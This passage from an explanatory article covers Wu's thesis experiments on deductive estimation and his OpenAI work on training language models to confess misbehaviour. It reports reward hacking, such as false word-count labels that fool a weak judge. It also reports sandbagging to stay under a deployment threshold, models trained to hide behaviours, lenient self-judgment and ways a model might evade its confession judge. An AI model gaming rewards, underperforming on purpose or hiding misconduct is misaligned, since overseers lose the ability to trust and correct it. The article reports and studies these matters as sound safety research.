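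In 2025 Neyman turned part of this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs share an output. If a circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about 2^n of the inputs ending in n zeros would give outputs that also end in n zeros. The chance that none would is about e^(−2^n), which is less than 1 in 10^444 for n = 10. Neyman conjectures that a fast program can recognise every circuit with no such input if given a reasonably short hint about that circuit, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no hint would make the program accept. A version requiring 100 per cent would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

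Even if explanations exist, they may be impossible to find. Cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast procedure can learn more from its code than from running it. Wu therefore hopes for something weaker. Because developers can watch a network throughout its training, an algorithm might build the explanation alongside it, one small update at a time. The explanation would need to cover only the structure that the model relies on, since the worst failures come from a model exploiting information that people lack. Wu writes that any hope of solving worst-case alignment problems in this way depends on that being possible. Watching training is still part of ARC's plan, but according to the 2026 account, ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example of finding structure and using it.

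### The second-argmax experiment

In the last chapter of the thesis, Wu tried using deductive estimation to train networks. The task, called second-argmax, was to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. For 0.4, 1.9 and 1.1, the answer is 3. Wu used recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a few internal values, called neurons, after each one. He made the networks too small to do the task perfectly.

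Training normally relies on a gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score. The gradient of accuracy measured on samples is zero, because the network is either right or wrong on each input and a tiny change in the weights almost never flips the result. Accuracy over all possible inputs does change gradually, but sampling does not show how. Developers usually train on cross-entropy instead, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Cross-entropy has a useful gradient, but it also rewards the network for raising p on inputs it already gets right, which can waste the capacity of a small network.

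With three inputs, Wu could calculate the accuracy exactly. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, and the network is linear for any given pattern of active ReLUs. Among input triples that share a pattern and have their largest and second-largest numbers in the same positions, those that the network answers correctly form a cone with flat sides. The chance that a random triple lands in the cone equals the share of a sphere's surface that the cone cuts out, which a classical theorem gives from the angles at the corners of that region. The sum of these chances over all cones is the accuracy, and it has a gradient.

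Wu first trained a three-neuron network on cross-entropy, then continued on the exact accuracy, which rose from 83.8 to 85.4 per cent. He compared this with Sigmoid Separation loss, a smoothed version of accuracy that he measured on samples. It equals

1/(1 + exp(m/0.01)),

where m is the right answer's logit minus the highest other logit, so only close calls have much effect on training. It raised accuracy by 0.93 percentage points, against 1.58 for the exact calculation. Training on the exact accuracy was unstable, however, and soon after its peak the network fell to 83.1 per cent, below where it had started.

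The exact method does not extend to longer lists, because the area formula works only in three dimensions and a network with eight inputs and six neurons would require adding up more than 10^16 cones. For these cases Wu designed a DPE called Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP). It begins with a separate normal distribution for each choice of largest and second-largest input. At every ReLU it splits each distribution into a piece where the value is positive and a piece where it is negative, calculates each piece's probability, mean and covariance, and treats each piece as normal again. To stop the number of pieces from doubling each time, it keeps only the 10,000 most probable. At the end it estimates how often the right logit is highest in each piece.

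Wu tested GMHP on 16 networks with four to eight inputs and three to six neurons, again starting from networks trained on cross-entropy. GMHP raised the accuracy of 11 of them, and Sigmoid Separation raised that of 14. GMHP did better than Sigmoid Separation on only three, and on one of those both methods lowered accuracy. The average gain was about 0.5 points for GMHP and 1.6 for Sigmoid Separation. GMHP's largest lead was on a network with four inputs and three neurons, where it added 1.98 points and Sigmoid Separation added 0.74. GMHP's estimates of that network's accuracy were many points too low, but they could still guide training because they rose along with the true accuracy.

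Wu calls this the "first compelling empirical example" of deductive estimators beating traditional machine learning methods. The claim is fair for most of these networks if the comparison is with cross-entropy, the standard choice. But Sigmoid Separation also relies on sampling, and it usually won. So the main problem with cross-entropy here was that it is the wrong target, and a better sampled target can fix that without any analysis of the network's structure. Deduction's clearest win, on three inputs, came from an exact calculation with no projection step. All the networks have fewer than 100 parameters, and both deductive methods depend on flat boundaries separating the right answers in this task. Wu acknowledges the small scale and narrow design. The experiment does show that a rough deductive estimate can guide training.

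### Later work on deductive estimates

The thesis also suggested judging such methods by comparing their accuracy with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC made competing with sampling on this measure its main goal during 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a progress report that cites Wu's thesis, describes an algorithm for estimating how much of a space lies on the chosen side of many planes at once, a problem at the core of GMHP. The algorithm uses polynomials where Wu used normal distributions, and it competes with sampling when the planes are random. ARC had no solution for planes produced by training, like those in Wu's networks.

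The method in the 2026 paper on random networks by Wilson Wu and colleagues extends covariance propagation. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth and at high enough precision, it takes less time than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly use ReLU. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, with the computation needed to sample N inputs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. ARC also used the estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked but was no better than ordinary training. The savings are in arithmetic operations, and the unoptimised code often ran slower than sampling. The methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd. AIcrowd and ARC are running a contest to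 improve them, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026).

Trained networks remain hard to understand, even on Wu's own task. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents second-argmax networks that its researchers tried to understand completely. They succeeded with a 10-parameter network, deriving its error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from its weights, and more or less succeeded with a 32-parameter one. In a 432-parameter network, which is right 95.3 per cent of the time, they identified several neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out, but they could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC has made that an open challenge, and says that doing as well as sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one, would be a major research breakthrough.

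## At OpenAI: training models to confess misbehaviour

Wu was working at OpenAI by December 2025, nine months after finishing his thesis, when the company published a paper on confessions that he co-wrote. His exact start date is not public. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* page, which covers the OpenAI researchers who mentor MATS fellows, gives his title as Member of Technical Staff (Alignment Research). A later version of the page lists his areas as interpretability, misalignment science, alignment training methods, adversarial robustness, and theoretical alignment and formal methods. He is the only one of the 18 mentors who lists theoretical alignment and formal methods, the area closest to the subject of his thesis.

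Wu gave a remote talk at Caltech on February 27, 2026. CAIA, which hosted it, described his work as training models to follow human instructions more reliably. The undated list *Individual Signatories* names Wu, identified as an OpenAI employee, among those who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on limits for AI.

### A separate reward for honesty

The Caltech talk was about confessions, the subject of the December paper, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* by Manas Joglekar and colleagues. The next month, four members of the team explained the idea more informally and added new results in a post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The method responds to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write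 a program may produce code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the user wanted. Barak, Wu and colleagues point out that nobody would need confessions if the scoring were impossible to exploit. They accept that it can be exploited, and train the model to report afterwards what it did.

After the model answers, a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) prompts it to write a two-part confession. The first part lists the objectives a good answer should have met and explains whether the answer met each one. The second lists uncertainties and conflicts, such as ambiguous instructions, safety issues and judgement calls. Another model, the judge, then scores the confession for honesty alone.

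Barak and colleagues compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. The model keeps the reward for its bad answer and earns a second one for admitting to it, whereas a person who turns themselves in usually loses whatever they gained by the offence. If a confession could reduce the first reward, training would encourage the model to hide its failures.

Because the judge does not need to know the correct answer to the original task, OpenAI can add confession training to all the reinforcement learning it does for its products, not only to tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Barak and colleagues think this would keep models from learning to be honest only in situations that look like safety tests, and would let the computation spent on honesty grow with that spent on making models more capable. The judge does not see the model's chain of thought,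 the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. In the discussion of the post, a co-author said that showing it to the judge did not seem to help much, and that the team wanted a method that would still work if this reasoning became unreadable.

### The incentive argument

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that learns to fool the grader of its answers usually won't also learn to fool the judge of its confessions, because honesty is the easier way to earn the reward for confessing.

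They give the example of a hard programming task on which the model has a 10 per cent chance of success if it tries honestly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader if it cheats. If a pass is worth 1, the average reward is 0.5 for cheating and 0.1 for honest work, so training favours cheating. The model then has to write its confession. If a lie would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession has the higher average reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. At an acceptance rate of 90 per cent, the average reward would be 0.9 for honesty and 0.5 for lying.

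There is reason to expect a high acceptance rate, because a model that cheated on purpose can show how, and the judge then has to check only that claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. More blatant cheating should be easier to prove.

With the same numbers, cheating and then confessing earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while an honest attempt followed by an equally credible report earns 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. The confession reward therefore makes cheating easier to see but gives the model no reason to stop. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour after the fact rather than prevent it, and they want to look for ways to improve the main answers too.

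The argument also assumes that the model knows what it did wrong. A model that believes a false date will report that its answer was correct, and rewarding honesty cannot change that unless the model notices the error. The team found that failures to confess were more common when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose.

The approach also assumes that the judge can understand the confession. One reader of the post imagined a subtle manipulation that the judge would have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing unaided. If the model explained it, the judge would have a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate. The model would then succeed 99.9 per cent of the time by admitting only to a few trivial faults, but only 95 per cent of the time by confessing fully. The reader suggested a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst fault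 the model accurately confesses. A co-author replied that the team was exploring judges with more computing time than the model they judge, and a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. Both changes would help, but the penalty works only if the judge discovers the omission.

Other readers raised the problem behind the diamond example in Wu's thesis. A model might learn to report what a person would conclude from the visible evidence instead of what it knows. In the vault example, it would report that the diamond was safe, and a judge looking at the cardboard picture would agree. One of the post's authors accepted that a model that perfectly predicts what the judge will believe may well learn to do this. He argued that a model that sometimes mispredicts the judge is safer admitting the truth, because it can supply the evidence.

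This reply is convincing for obvious cheating by current models, but less so for a model much more capable than its judge. It is weakest for deceptive alignment, where the model may know that it is no longer in training and no reward is at stake. The author hoped that training could make honesty a reflex, just as it could make a model always put an exclamation mark after the word "apple". He added that a model aware of this reflex might try to get around it by writing misleading material into its own context before confessing, and that nobody yet knows how to stop this.

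### Fooling one judge and not the other

The team tested the incentive argument by using a weak judge for both rewards. The tasks set a number of words for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even when the number was wrong, although it had noted in its chain of thought that the counts might not be exact. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to alternate the counts and added the labels, but had not met the requirement.

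Wu explained in an online exchange about the paper that the judge at first recognised about half of the answers with the wrong number of words. That share fell as the model learned tricks like the false labels. Over the same period, the model's confession rate for these answers rose to nearly 100 per cent.

This is the best evidence for the argument, since the same weak judge rewarded both the answers and the confessions, and the model learned to fool it only about the answers. But Wu acknowledged that the team had not repeated the training without the confession reward, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from that reward. He expected confessions would have been much less accurate without it. The task also suits confessions unusually well, because even a judge that counts poorly can check one sentence that the model has identified as wrong.

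### What training changed

For the January post, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. They used tests unlike the training tasks, each with its own definition of bad behaviour. A separate model sorted the confessions into five groups. The first was for confessions that identified the bad behaviour as the reason the answer had failed an objective. The other four were for confessions that mentioned the behaviour without connecting it to a failure, expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened, left it out, or denied it.

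Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Even before training, most of these confessions correctly denied the bad behaviour or did not mention it. When the model had misbehaved, training moved many confessions from the "unsure" group to the full admission group.

The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model learns that OpenAI will not deploy it if it scores above 50 per cent, so it may give wrong answers on purpose. After training, the model made full admissions less often on this test. The team read the confessions and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the threshold.

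That explanation is plausible, and it shows how much the results depend on the definition of a confession. According to Wu, the December paper's test counted a confession if it suggested that the model had answered problems incorrectly. The January sorting also required the motive. Sandbagging differs from ordinary error in its motive, so a confession that omits the motive could be mistaken for an admission of incompetence. A reader worried that confession training might work for reward hacking while making models less likely to reveal other kinds of misalignment. A co-author agreed that confessions are currently better at establishing what a model did than why, and promised more study before OpenAI deployed them. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment Science* lists confessions among that team's recent research.

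It is also unclear whether training made the model more honest. The team looked for cases in which the untrained model had deliberately left its misbehaviour out of a confession, and Wu reported that they found none. Training therefore had little or no lying to remove in these tests. A critic suggested that it had instead made confessions more thorough, or made the model readier to admit to things. Wu thought this might be true, but did not rule out that honesty had improved too. He said the model had probably not just learned the training judge's preferences, because the final tests used a different judge prompt. But he also noted that the training judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and that on some tests the model had become slightly more likely to confess to things it had not done.

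Wu argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the right answer is nearly the same as being more honest. That is fair when a user wants to know whether a program works, but the difference matters a great deal for deceptive alignment, because a model with something to hide could be thorough about everything else. To measure honesty, the team would need a test in which a model lies in its confessions before it is trained to confess.

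### Confessions and the chain of thought

Developers already look for misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and Barak and colleagues regard confessions as a complement to this. They say that training rewards a confession specifically for honesty, while the only pressure on the chain of thought is to help with the task. Confessions may also remain useful if models' reasoning stops being readable, since the December paper found that they work even when the model writes no chain of thought.

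The January post includes a first comparison, using datasets that OpenAI had built to measure how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The measure, g-mean², is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without the property that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that is right on 90 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second would score 0.72, and one that flags every case would score zero.

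In many cases, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved the score. Barak and colleagues were not surprised, because many of the tests measure whether a hint or a bias influenced the answer, which is not exactly misbehaviour. They expect reward hacking to be a fairer test. The results so far support using confessions alongside the chain of thought, but not replacing it.

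Another difficulty is that confessions have a fixed form, so a model might answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. That problem could appear in the chain of thought, where the model writes whatever helps it with the task. The confession's section on uncertainties leaves some room for unexpected problems, but the model has to recognise them as worth reporting.

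Barak and colleagues also suggested that a confessing model might have an advantage over an outside monitor. It has the same weights as the model that gave the answer, and it can draw on the internal values computed while answering, including reasoning it never wrote down. They planned to test whether models report more accurately on their own answers than on another model's.

Two months later, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) published evidence of an effect in the opposite direction in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked ten models to rate the same actions in different formats, such as in a user's message or in the model's own previous turn, where the action appears when a model confesses. Models were more lenient when the action was in their own turn, especially if they had actually produced it. Just telling a model that it had produced the action had little effect.

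On a programming task, they measured the probability that the model would rate a randomly chosen solution that passed its tests above one that failed. It was 0.99 when the code appeared in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. Most of the excess leniency went to incorrect code, which is where an honest report matters most. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files.

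Wu had asked the researchers whether models judge themselves more leniently than they judge others in this format, which he confirmed was the one used for confessions. After seeing a further graph, he concluded that they do, and wrote that he was "somewhat surprised". The models in the study had not been trained to confess, and such training might reduce the bias. But the result weakens the case for assuming that a model is the most reliable source on its own behaviour.

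### Other tests of self-reporting

The blogger abhishuoza independently tried to reproduce the confession results with a much smaller model, of about 8 billion parameters. He or she trained the model until it persistently hacked its rewards, and found that its confessions still became more honest with training. They stayed honest when instructions pressured the model to hide the truth, unless the instructions included an explicit jailbreak (a prompt designed to override safety training). Honesty depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work, which fits the finding that confusion causes more failures than concealment does.

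A different method produced stronger results against deliberate lying. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual errors in their answers to simple questions, then interrogated them about hidden objectives. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of accusations that are correct. The trained models scored 0.98 out of 1, while a model without this training lied and scored 0. Interrogation also recovered 28 to 100 per cent of the hidden objective's details from the trained models, compared with none from the model without the training.

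However, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, a 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, reports that models trained this way make more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in the training examples. In half of those examples, the model gives a false answer and then admits it. OpenAI's method does not train the model on scripted lies, but it does adjust the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could change those answers too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to avoid this risk by putting the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the main model works.

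Training can also make models less likely to confess. *AuditBench* (2026) describes versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B that were each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained not to admit to it. The models confessed less often afterwards, even on 50 prompts not used in training, though the size of the drop depended on the training method. None of these models had received confession training, so it is unknown which kind of training would have the stronger effect on a model that received both.

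Some models confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers questioned the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four of the AuditBench behaviours, which it had not been trained to show. It falsely confessed in response to 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each behaviour (17.5 to 20 per cent). Two Qwen models did so for no more than one question out of 40 (2.5 per cent). If 1 per cent of a model's answers were bad and it confessed to all of them, about 29 per cent of its confessions would be true at a false confession rate of 2.5 per cent, but only about 5 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent.
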